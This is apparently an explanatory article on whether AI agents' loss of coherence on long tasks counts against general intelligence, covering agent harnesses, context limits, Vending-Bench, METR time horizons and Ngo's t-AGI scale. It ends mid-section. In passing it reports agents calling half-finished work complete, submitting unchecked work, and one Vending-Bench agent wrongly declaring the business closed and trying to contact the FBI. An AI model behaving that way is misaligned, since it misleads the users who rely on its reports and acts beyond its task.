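# Loss of coherence over long tasks as evidence against general intelligence in AI

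## What it means for an AI agent to lose coherence

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and receiving their results until a task ends. Companies sell agents for work that takes many actions, such as repairing software, and researchers have put them in charge of small businesses, some simulated and some real. Agents that handle short tasks well often go wrong on long ones. An agent may contradict an earlier decision, report a half-finished job as complete, or move away from the goal its user set. Some people conclude from such failures that these systems lack general intelligence. Whether that follows depends on what fails and on what "general intelligence" requires.

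Researchers usually call the missing quality "coherence". *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, defines it as the consistency of an agent's actions with "a single evolving representation of the goal and the plan toward it". The definition should also include accuracy, because an agent could spend days making consistent plans for an event in a hall whose owner has cancelled the booking. Long-run coherence therefore means keeping the goal, the plan and the picture of the situation consistent and accurate over many steps.

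### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words that the model handles as numbers. The model retains nothing of an exchange after it finishes its reply, so the next call starts from its training and whatever text the software supplies.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, turns these separate calls into continuous work. The software assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of tools, some facts about the computer and the user's request. If the model replies with a message to the user, the loop stops. The reply may instead be a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command that lists the files in a folder. The software then runs the command, adds the output to the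 end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model for its next reply. Each pass through the loop is one step, and an agent can take hundreds of steps before its final message.

Suppose an agent has three weeks to organise a conference on flood defences for 200 town engineers. Its tools are a web search, an email account and a spreadsheet. The model's first reply is a search for halls. The software runs the search and appends the results to the prompt, and the model's second reply is an email to the cheapest hall. The agent's whole understanding of the project, including that it has already emailed the hall, consists of text in the prompt.

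The basic loop also doesn't check whether the work is complete. It stops when the model produces a message without a tool request. Developers can add checks. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends that agents get "ground truth" from their surroundings at each step, such as the result of running the code they have written. It also mentions limiting the number of steps so that a run doesn't go on forever.

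An agent's prompt grows with every step, but a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time. This limit is its context window, and the model's own reply counts towards it. Even before the window is full, models recall information from it less accurately as the number of tokens rises, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. Engineers call this effect "context rot", and some models decline more gently than others. Anthropic gives two reasons for it. The model relates every token to every other, so 1,000 tokens make a million pairs and 100,000 tokens make ten billion. Training text also contains more short sequences than long ones, so models get less practice with connections across a long text.

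When the window nears its limit, the software has to remove something. The common method is compaction, in which the model summarizes the work so far and a new window opens with the summary in place of the full record. Codex does this automatically once the text passes a set length. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs, discards repetitive tool output, and carries over the five files it opened most recently. The model has to choose what to discard before anyone knows what later steps will need. In the conference example, the summary might record the booking but omit a line in the owner's email saying that the hall has no kitchen. This would cause a problem only when the agent hired a caterer.

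Developers therefore keep some information outside the window, most simply as notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets a model create, read, update and delete files that persist from one session to the next. Anthropic describes an agent playing the video game Pokémon that kept tallies and maps in its notes over thousands of steps, and read them to resume play after its window was cleared. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that stores a complete log of events, so that the agent can go back to passages that a summary left out. Developers can also give part of the job to a helper agent with an empty window, which does its own long search and returns a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

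All of this surrounding software, including the loop, tools, notes, checks, restarts and helpers, is called the harness. Because an agent is always a model running in a harness, it can be hard to tell which of the two caused a failure on a long task. For example, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so engineers added resets to the harness. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, did not do this, and the resets were no longer useful.

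### Drift, looping and compounding error

Drift is gradual movement away from the assigned goal or from established facts. Say the conference agent begins by inviting engineers who have built flood defences. A well-known economist agrees to give one talk, and the agent looks for speakers who would go well with her. They suggest others. By the third week most of the programme concerns the economics of insurance, and the engineers have a single afternoon. Each invitation was reasonable given the one before, so the error shows only when somebody compares the programme with the original request.

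Looping means repeating an action or message that no longer helps. It differs from the normal loop that all agents run in. For example, an agent emails a caterer at an out-of-date address, and the message bounces. The agent reads the error notice and resends the same message forty times without looking for another address or another caterer.

With compounding error, an early mistake makes later mistakes more likely or spoils the result of later steps. Suppose the agent misreads the capacity of the hall as 220 when it is 120, then sells 200 tickets, orders 200 lunches and reserves hotel rooms to match. It does each of these jobs competently, but each one adds to the cost of correcting the first mistake. This agent has not drifted, since it is still working towards the conference its user asked for.

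In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by agents built on GPT-5 and Claude models, in tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and robots. They sorted the failures into seven categories, including forgetting a constraint, acting on a false assumption, planning badly and accumulating earlier errors, and they stress that one run can belong to several. In one example, a command fails because the agent lacks permission. The agent misses the error message and issues more commands that depend on the change the failed command was supposed to make.

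A language model sorted most of the failures in that study. The researchers compared its labels with those of human experts on 40 runs, using kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.84 between the model and the humans, and 0.61 among the humans. The people who wrote the categories sometimes disagreed about which one a failure belonged to, so the exact shares of each kind of failure are somewhat uncertain.

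Any of these failures can lead to derailment, the point in a run after which the agent stops making progress and seldom recovers. But they don't always. For example, an agent may send three useless emails and then find the right address.

### What "long" can mean

Claims about long tasks use at least three measures of length, and a task can be long by one and short by the others.

One measure of a task's length is the number of steps it requires, which Wang and colleagues define as the fewest useful actions an ideal agent would need to finish. They count eight for buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site. A long log is poor evidence of a long task, since an agent may take fifty actions on a short one if it keeps failing at a single step. Step counts are also hard to compare across different kinds of work. Wang and colleagues note that a robot agent may move a single block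 reliably but fail completely when a task needs three moves in sequence, while agents on websites can remain reliable at similar step counts.

Another measure is running time, the hours or days the agent operates. It includes waiting and depends on the speed of the model and the tools. A report that an agent worked alone for a whole day gives its running time, which would have been longer if a slower model had done the same work.

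The remaining measure is the time a skilled person would need for the same task. The research organisation METR uses it for its time horizons, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person ten hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

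Three invented jobs from the conference show how far the measures can diverge:

| Job | Steps required | Running time | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 300 registrations one by one against a list | 300 | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Wait for the hall's reply, then answer it | 5 | 9 days | 10 minutes |
| Build a timetable without clashes from 200 proposals | 20 | 15 minutes | 3 working days |

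An agent might manage the timetable but lose its place among the registrations. It would then have succeeded at a task that is long in human hours and failed at one that is long in steps. Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, is long mainly in steps, and most of its decisions are simple.

The size of the context window is also a separate matter. Chen and colleagues point out that a harness can get an agent through a long task with a small window by summarising often, and that a model with a very large window may still start every session with no record of the last one.

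### Tiers, and why one weakness can matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Many writers treat it as a threshold that a system has or has not crossed, while tier schemes use a series of levels instead. The best-known scheme, *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), rates a system's performance against that of people. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult. The levels above these begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles and end with systems that outperform everyone. To reach a general level, a system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023 the scheme placed ChatGPT and its rivals at "Emerging", although they already wrote short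 essays at the "Competent" level.

Morris and colleagues say that failing a few tasks that people can typically do is enough to deny a system a level in their scheme. They do not require success on every task, because individual people also have uneven abilities and are still generally intelligent. They publish no fixed list of tasks, so the scheme leaves open whether organising something over three weeks counts. They grade autonomy, meaning how much control people hand over to the system, on a separate scale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that autonomy is therefore not a condition of the main classification.

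*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores systems on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, against the standard of a well-educated adult. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. The researchers warn that a system could reach 90% with that zero and still have a kind of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do. They regard very long context windows as a workaround that breaks down on tasks requiring days or weeks of accumulated context.

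*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) builds this concern into its scoring. On retrieving what it has learned, GPT-5 scores 67 out of 100 for fluency and 0 for avoiding invented facts. The ordinary average is 33.5, but the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, is about 0.1 because of the zero. "Coherence" in that title means balance between abilities, not behaviour over time. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's newer framework, which compares systems with a representative sample of adults on each of ten abilities. Long-run coherence is not one of the ten, but memory, planning and monitoring one's own thinking are, and all three bear on it.

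### What the dispute is about

Some people hold that general intelligence includes the ability to pursue a goal over time. On this view, an agent that cannot keep a small business or a long project on course lacks general intelligence, however well it does on short tasks. Others regard coherence as a matter of degree. They point out that agents now complete longer tasks than earlier ones did, and expect failures to become less common as this trend continues. Still others blame the harness for many of the failures, or deny that general intelligence requires long unsupervised work.

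Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of a term, which no experiment can settle. The rest is about facts. The parties disagree about what breaks in long runs and whether small errors multiply until length alone makes an agent fail. They also disagree about whether notes, checks and helper agents can repair the damage, and whether a system that needs such help should get credit for the result. Some think the growth in measured time horizons answers the objection, while others think it only postpones it.

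## The view that losing coherence rules out general intelligence

The argument from lost coherence to a lack of general intelligence comes in two versions. The constitutive version is about the meaning of the term. It holds that pursuing a goal over time is part of what general intelligence is, much as staying afloat is part of what makes a boat seaworthy. A boat that sinks after an hour isn't seaworthy, and nobody has to find out why it sank before saying so. The argument runs:

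1. A generally intelligent system can keep pursuing a goal for a long time, in many kinds of work and despite unexpected events.
2. Today's agents lose coherence when they try to do this.
3. Therefore, today's agents are not generally intelligent.

The evidential version treats the breakdown as a symptom:

1. In some long tasks, an agent can do every part when it meets that part alone.
2. The agent still breaks down over the whole task.
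3. The best explanation is that it lacks an ability that nearly all long tasks need, such as tracking the state of the world or noticing its own errors.
4. A system that lacks such an ability is not generally intelligent.
5. Therefore, the agent is not generally intelligent.

The evidential version depends on the cause of a failure. If the conference agent books two halls because a software fault wiped its notes, the failure is weak evidence about the agent's abilities, and the third premise loses its support. The constitutive version doesn't depend on the cause, but it requires agreement about the definition of general intelligence.

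Few researchers state either argument this flatly. More often they state one of the premises while discussing what is wrong with current models.

### Definitions that mention goals

Support for the constitutive version comes partly from definitions of intelligence that predate today's agents. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) compared definitions from psychologists and found that many linked intelligence to success, which implies a goal. Its summary is that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) criticises definitions of this kind and cites a variant from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which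 requires "complex goals in complex environments".

None of these definitions mentions duration, so the constitutive version needs a further step. Long projects run into unplanned events. The main speaker at the flood conference withdraws, the hall raises its price, and a rail strike begins the day before. Each time, the agent has to work out what has changed, find another way to proceed and return to the same aim. If it changes its aim at every obstacle, it will seldom achieve the original one. On this argument, keeping the same aim through surprises is a large part of achieving any difficult goal, so an agent that can't do it has little of the ability these definitions describe.

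That step is reasonable, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the argument needs. An agent that repairs a program in twenty minutes has achieved a goal. If it fails at projects that take three weeks, it achieves fewer goals than a system that succeeds at both, so it is less intelligent. McCarthy also treated intelligence as a matter of degree. He answered "No" to the question of whether a machine's intelligence is a yes-or-no matter, and he suggested calling some programs "somewhat intelligent".

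The mathematical form of Legg and Hutter's definition makes this explicit. They give an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

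An agent that runs a simulated business well but loses coherence after collecting half of the available reward still earns half of what that environment could contribute to its score. If the environment gives reward only at the end, the agent earns nothing from it. Losing coherence therefore lowers the score, perhaps by a lot, but the formula has no threshold below which an agent stops being intelligent. The weights partly support critics who point to failures at easy jobs, since failing in a simple environment lowers the score more. But "simple" here means short to describe, and a shop with customers and suppliers may be easy for a person to run and still take a very long program to simulate.

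Legg and Hutter also warn against treating success over long periods as strong evidence of intelligence. A system might eventually solve a hard problem by trying a vast number of solutions, which takes time but little intelligence. They consider speed of learning a better sign.

Not everyone accepts that intelligence requires goals. Lewis Terman, who adapted an early French intelligence test for American use, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) calls it "debatable" whether goals are a requirement. Even Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense". They set the possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. They include goals in their definition partly to make intelligence measurable, and that reason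 is too weak to support the constitutive version.

### OpenAI's definition and its five levels

The wording that most supports the constitutive version is in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison dates the charter to April 2018. An agent that needs someone to check its progress every hour isn't highly autonomous, and much paid work consists of projects that last for weeks.

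However, the charter's standard is "most" valuable work, so a system could fail at long projects and still qualify if shorter jobs made up enough of the total. Whether they do depends on how one divides and prices the work. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the phrase "economically valuable work" contains a value judgement.

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale for AI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Reasoners solve problems at a human level, and AI at the top level can do the work of an organisation. According to the news site PYMNTS, the agents at level 3 can spend several days acting for a user. The scale therefore includes a length of time, and a system that answers doctoral-level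 questions but goes off course after an afternoon would reach only level 2.

OpenAI's scale supports the constitutive version less than it seems to. It makes persistence over days a condition of being an "agent" in OpenAI's sense, but leaves open whether persistence is a condition of general intelligence. Goldman (2024) points out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that the term AGI appears nowhere on the list. AGI could belong at level 5, level 4 or somewhere else.

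OpenAI's leaders have since used the term loosely. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) keeps AGI as the company's mission but doesn't define it. In remarks reported by Windows Central, he said "we never defined that" and proposed agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by". He suggested reserving the term "superintelligence" for a system that could do a better job than any person in a role such as chief executive of a major company. This places running a large organisation beyond AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that when the company released the model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed it had reached AGI. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

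A supporter of the constitutive version can still adopt the 2018 wording, as many people do, but can't claim that the field, or even the company that wrote it, has settled on it.

### Which people the constitutive version would exclude

If general intelligence required doing the work of an organisation, nobody would have it, because no single person does that work alone. A more modest condition, such as running a small business for a year without losing track of what needs doing, would still exclude many people. People abandon degrees, neglect projects and forget promises they made months earlier.

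A harder case comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company SSI. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after some kind of brain damage. The man remained articulate, solved small puzzles and seemed fine on tests, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever was retelling the case from memory to make a point about emotions, so it is only an illustration. Still, most people would hesitate to say that this man had no general intelligence. People with severe amnesia raise a similar difficulty.

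One reply is that the first premise requires an ability, not success every time. Someone whose café fails has usually sustained other goals for years, such as raising a child or paying off a loan. This reply accounts for ordinary failures but not for the man with the brain injury.

Another reply is to compare machines with a typical adult, so that individual exceptions don't matter. Hendrycks and colleagues do this when they score systems against a well-educated adult. I think this is the better reply, but it shows only that an agent that fails the test falls short of typical human ability in one important respect. The same is true of some people whom everyone regards as generally intelligent.

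### What breakdown on easy tasks might reveal

The evidential version needs tasks that are long but easy, because failure at a hard task might only show that the task was hard. Backlund and Petersson (2025) designed *Vending-Bench* as such a task. The agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, where it orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Every model tested had runs that derailed.

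In one run, an agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It then announced that the business was closing, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. The agent could easily do the arithmetic and write the emails, but it failed to check whether the goods were there, and later to question its assumption that they had arrived.

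Backlund and Petersson asked why models that did so well on tests had not become digital colleagues, and wrote that "something is clearly missing". They credited John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with suggesting that the missing piece was long-term coherence.

Schulman was more cautious in 2024. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, the idea that coherence is the main gap comes largely from the interviewer, Patel, who suggested that models might already match the smartest people over a short stretch of text. Schulman agreed that models "might just get stuck and get lost", and thought better performance on long tasks "might go quite far". But he also listed other weaknesses, including trouble thinking hard and paying attention to what a user asked, and did not expect a small improvement in coherence "to be all it takes to get to AGI".

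Schulman also suggested, in a point that bears on the third premise, that people probably use the same mental machinery to plan for next month as for ten years ahead. If so, planning over time is one ability with many uses, and a system that lacked it would be missing something general. From this guess about people, Schulman drew the hopeful lesson that models might reach a point after which they could suddenly handle much longer tasks.

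Sutskever's example is shorter and in some ways more damaging. A user asks a model to fix a bug in a program, and the model apologises and introduces a second bug. When the user points that out, the model apologises again and brings back the first one, and the two can alternate indefinitely. This failure doesn't require days of work or a full context window, and the first bug is recorded only a few messages back. If the model can't use that record, its problem is with noticing and correcting errors, and long tasks expose the problem because they give the model more chances to make errors.

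Sutskever said he wasn't sure how this could happen, but suggested two explanations. One, which he called whimsical, is that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful results, makes models too narrowly focused. The other is that companies base their training tasks on the tests whose results they will publish, while models generalise poorly from what they practise. He compared a model to a student who wins programming contests after 10,000 hours of practice, but has a less successful career than a talented classmate who practised for 100. On this account, high scores overstate a model's general ability, and failures on simple work reflect it more accurately.

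Others describe the missing ability as executive function, the psychologists' term for the mental control that lets a person hold a goal in mind, plan, resist distraction and notice when something has gone wrong. The term describes many of the failures well, but it explains little until someone shows that one underlying weakness causes them all. An agent might forget a constraint for one reason and repeat an email for another.

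Andrej Karpathy, who also helped found OpenAI, compares agents to interns who mostly can't do the job yet because they lack enough intelligence and enough context, according to thezvi's paraphrase in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Only the lack of intelligence would support the third premise, since an intern who fails because nobody explained the job has not shown a lack of ability.

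### Whether the missing ability is missing, and whether it is general

Vending-Bench also provides evidence against the third premise. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept track of stock and daily sales, worked out that it sold more at weekends and stuck to its strategy to the end. On average over five runs, it also did better than the one person who tried the task. A system that can sometimes do this doesn't simply lack the ability to follow a business over many steps.

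A supporter could answer that the good run never tested whether the agent can recover from error. Perhaps no delivery went astray, so the agent never had to discover a mistake of its own. On this view, agents would lack that ability, which fits Backlund and Petersson's report that they rarely recovered from a meltdown. One could check this by planting the same false belief halfway through many runs, including those going well, and counting how many agents corrected it.

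The fourth premise needs more defence than it usually gets. Sutskever's brain-injured man lacked something he needed for almost every decision, and his test results did not reveal it, which supports the idea that good scores can hide a serious gap. But a doctor would probably say that he had lost one important function, not his general intelligence. An ability can be useful in nearly every task and still be only one part of intelligence.

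Supporters can fill this gap in two ways. They can say that general intelligence requires the ability by definition, but the evidential version then depends on the constitutive one. Or they can say that a system without the ability fails at too many of the things people do. A post from early 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Ajeya Cotra edits, takes roughly the second approach. It argues that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is not AGI because people do useful cognitive tasks that the model can't, such as managing a profitable vending machine. According to a footnote, agents do worse on long, open-ended projects because of shortcomings in core abilities, including learning on the job and flexible long-term memory, and better software around the model probably would not be enough to fix this. The second argument is stronger because it rests on how much work the weakness affects, but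 it is easier to overturn because each new task that agents master removes some of the evidence.

The evidential version excludes fewer people than the constitutive one, because its supporters look for the cause of a lapse before drawing a conclusion from it. A tired clerk who sends the same letter twice can notice the mistake and would do so after a night's sleep. Supporters must make the same allowance for AI agents, though, and rule out causes such as missing information before blaming the model.

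### Whether the failure has to last

A present failure is enough to support the claim that a particular system lacks general intelligence. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not keep track of its deliveries in 2025, a later model's success doesn't make that untrue. But critics often want to claim that language models as a kind cannot be generally intelligent, and for that the failure has to persist as models improve. Yann LeCun's argument that errors multiply with length, if right, would give a reason to expect it to persist.

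Schulman gave reasons to expect the opposite. He told Patel that most training data at the time consisted of single steps, that training on longer projects had barely begun, and that there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit". Of Sutskever's two explanations, the first is the choice of training tasks, which companies can change, but the second is poor generalisation, which he regards as a fundamental problem.

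Later developments partly support Schulman's expectation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that on 6 September 2026 OpenAI said its systems could complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is the company's own assessment, and people still decide what needs doing and assign it in bounded pieces. It is evidence against the claim that agents can't sustain work of that size, but it is weaker evidence on whether they can keep a loosely defined project on course, which the vending-machine agents failed to do.

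Sutskever's point about training also implies that a model trained on tasks that resemble the published tests may pass a test of long-run coherence without having acquired the general ability. A critic can therefore dismiss any success as practice, and a supporter of current models can dismiss any failure as a gap in training that the next version will fill. The critic can resolve this by naming in advance a long, unfamiliar task made of easy parts, and accepting that an agent that completes it reliably has the ability in question.

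## The view that coherence is a matter of degree and is growing

Some researchers ask how long a task can be before an agent fails, rather than whether it passes a long test, and they expect the answer to keep rising. The best-known version of this view is in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) by Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time. Ngo proposes placing AI systems on a scale of time instead of treating AGI as a threshold. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. The AI system may use any amount of time.

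### Ngo's scale

Ngo gives examples of what a system would have to do better than the experts at each level:

| Time t | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognising objects in pictures |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions |
| 1 day | Negotiating business deals, developing new apps, running experiments |
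| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising large projects, writing an operating system |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The flood conference takes three weeks to organise, so an agent that lets the programme drift into insurance economics has failed at a task near the one-month level. It could still be a one-hour AGI. It could even be a one-month AGI if it beat the experts at most other month-long tasks, because the definition covers a wide range of tasks. A supporter of the constitutive version would have to say which value of t counts as general intelligence, and Ngo doesn't pick one.

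Ngo expects each level to be harder to reach than the one before. He calls coherence over time "a very difficult problem, and one humans still struggle at", even though he assumes that evolution selected strongly for it. Language models also struggle because the longer a run lasts, the less it resembles their training. Training on long tasks takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers can collect fewer examples. Ngo also mentions possible weaknesses in the design of current models, but gives them little weight because he expects fixes.

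One commenter on the post doubted the evolutionary point, suggesting that early humans may not have needed much coherence beyond a day and that abstract planning may be only about 50,000 years old. If so, human lapses are poor evidence that coherence is hard to build. Another replied that long before farming, people had to plan months ahead to choose where to live and hunt. Neither offered evidence, and Ngo's other reasons don't depend on who is right.

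In 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. GPT-4 was already available then, and it has a time horizon of about four minutes on METR's software tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Ngo's scale is stricter than METR's because it requires a system to beat most experts at most kinds of thinking.

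He also made predictions for the end of 2025, each of which he thought more likely than not. AI would design, write and distribute whole apps by itself, and would beat any human at any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. The best humans would still be better at "robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days". The ten-minute prediction looks too optimistic. METR (2026) said in January that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software, partly because the models perceive screens poorly.

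### From a failure to a date

If coherence is measured by how long a system can sustain it, then failing at a month-long project shows that the system can't yet stay coherent for a month. A critic who cites the failure as evidence against general intelligence must also explain why that length will stop growing. People who extrapolate from its growth so far see no sign that it will. In their view, the objection is true of today's agents but will stop being true at a date that can be roughly estimated.

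Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Beyond the Last Horizon*, the forecasting group AI Futures calculated that at this rate horizons would reach a day in 2028, a week in 2030, a year around 2035 and a human lifetime around 2040. More recently, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extended a line through newer models to horizons of 40 hours (a working week), 167 hours (a working month) and 2,000 hours (a working year), and labelled the resulting dates an extrapolation "if the fitted trend continues".

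Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their target partly because of Ngo's scale, on which a one-month AGI would surpass people at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Their other reason was that new employees often need about a month to become useful, so a system with a one-month horizon might learn a job as they do.

However, METR's time horizon differs from the t in Ngo's scale. Kwa and colleagues say in a footnote that their forecast concerns one-month software tasks and not one-month AGI, though they think a system that could do those tasks might be broadly capable. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, questions whether an hour-long horizon means that AI can perform most one-hour tasks. One reason for doubt is METR's own estimate, in a note, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A growing time horizon on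 software tasks therefore supports the claim that coherence is growing in software, but the claim about general intelligence needs similar trends in other kinds of work.

There is some direct evidence that agents have become less prone to particular failures. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from 2023 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. Repeating a failed action accounted for 12 of the GPT-4 failures and 2 of the o1 failures. But o1 gave up too early or submitted work without checking it in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The researchers suggest that this may be because o1 was failing at harder tasks. The samples are small, and they show improvement in recovering from errors more clearly than in finishing a job.

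Ngo and his readers also disagreed about how fast coherence would grow. His own "very haphazard" guess was that t would increase tenfold every year and a half, so that systems would stay coherent over several days in 2029 or 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads AI Futures, expected this by the end of 2027. He expected systems to be good at tasks of about 2,000 seconds (roughly half an hour) in 2026, and thought they would then quickly generalise to longer tasks and speed up AI research. OpenAI's September 2026 claim about research tasks fits Kokotajlo's date better than Ngo's, but it covers one field, and both men were predicting ability across nearly all intellectual work.

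### Whether long projects split into short ones

Ngo's scale stops at one year because he thinks longer projects can almost always be broken into shorter tasks. He admits that knowing the whole project often helps, but thinks a person can usually do each part without that knowledge. His example is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers that took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove.

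If this premise held for every length, coherence would hardly matter, because a system that worked well for an hour could do a month's work as a series of one-hour tasks. Ngo doesn't go that far, since he lists founding a startup as a one-month task, not a one-hour task. He must think that dividing a startup into one-hour tasks loses something important, while dividing a ten-year project into one-year tasks loses little.

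Finding a hall for the conference, comparing caterers and printing badges are separate jobs, and a different agent could do each with a short set of instructions. The conference went wrong in the balance of its programme, which is harder to divide because each invitation looks reasonable alone. Someone could still add a short job of comparing the programme with the original request every Friday, which would probably have caught the drift. The project splits well as long as somebody knows what jobs it needs, and a page or two can record how things stand.

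Fermat's Last Theorem is a less convenient example than it seems. Andrew Wiles worked on his proof for about seven years. A reader can divide the finished proof into results and check them one at a time, but nobody could have listed those results when he began, because much of the work was finding out what the parts were. So the premise can be true of a completed project without helping the person starting it.

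Another commenter objected that gaining expertise is itself a long task. Learning to be a surgeon takes years, and a trainee can't hand the third year to someone who missed the first two. The commenter argued that if AI systems could do every existing profession but couldn't learn new ones, people would still have a place in the economy and the systems would not yet match human ability.

### A month of research on lidar

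Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, developed a similar objection from his own experience. He worked on the early design of an unusual type of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and spent a month or two puzzling over how to think about the device and estimate its performance. By the end he had a set of concepts specific to it. If someone suggested a weaker laser, he could immediately list the effects on performance and then possible remedies, even if no one had raised the question before.

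Byrnes argued that the useful part of the month was building this understanding, which no list of separate tasks would capture. A stranger who took over halfway through with a few pages of notes would have to redo much of the work. Byrnes thought that language models could never do this kind of research without new algorithmic breakthroughs. They learn an enormous amount in training, but what they learn during a task has to fit into the context window, and he doubted that the window could substitute for training. As he put it, no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-3, its much more capable successor.

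He contrasted this with summarising a 10,000-page book, which would also take a person about a month but which he thought models might soon be able to do. Two month-long tasks could therefore differ greatly in difficulty for AI, depending on what the person does during the month.

Byrnes proposed a different measure, adapted from a book by Cal Newport. Newport asks how many months it would take to train a bright graduate to do a task. For language models, Byrnes would replace the graduate with a person who had read the entire internet. Ngo replied that many tasks a graduate could do without training were still beyond the AI of 2023, such as finishing a long video game, summarising a whole book or spending a month planning an event.

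Ngo said that his scale already covered the lidar example. A month of original research is a one-month task, so he would expect it to need a one-month AGI. He agreed that month-long tasks would not all become possible at once, but predicted that they would become possible closer together than people who ignored the scale would expect. He also thought the book summary was harder than Byrnes suggested. AI might soon write a passable one, but he thought it would be much longer before AI could match an expert who had a month to explore how the book's ideas fitted together.

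Ngo's reply preserves the definition of a one-month AGI but weakens the extrapolation. If lidar research and book summaries can become possible years apart, a system's success at one kind of month-long task is limited evidence about the other kind. METR's software tasks are more like the book summaries than the lidar research, because METR designed them to need little background knowledge. Kwa and colleagues also tried some repairs from METR's own code, where background knowledge did matter. One of these, writing simple comments in ten files, took the code's maintainers less than five minutes and a skilled outsider more than an hour and a half. AI agents failed at it in all 30 attempts.

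The comparison also shows that a task has no single length. The same repair takes five minutes for someone who has spent months with the code and ninety minutes for a newcomer. Byrnes had suggested that the human expert should start out knowing only things that many internet pages explain. Under that rule, acquiring any other understanding the expert needs counts as part of the task, so the lidar question that Byrnes could answer in a second becomes a task of a month or more. Ngo resisted applying the rule to questions that an expert had prepared for in advance, which he considered an unfair choice of test.

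### Why general intelligence might need an infinite horizon

In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues give an argument that seems to help the critics. If an AGI can complete every task that expert humans can, and succeeds at least 80% of the time, then it can do so on tasks that need a month of human work, and its 80% horizon is at least a month. The same reasoning applies to tasks that need ten years, or any other period, so Kwa and colleagues call its horizon infinite. They add that such a system wouldn't be able to do everything, but no task would be out of its reach because of length.

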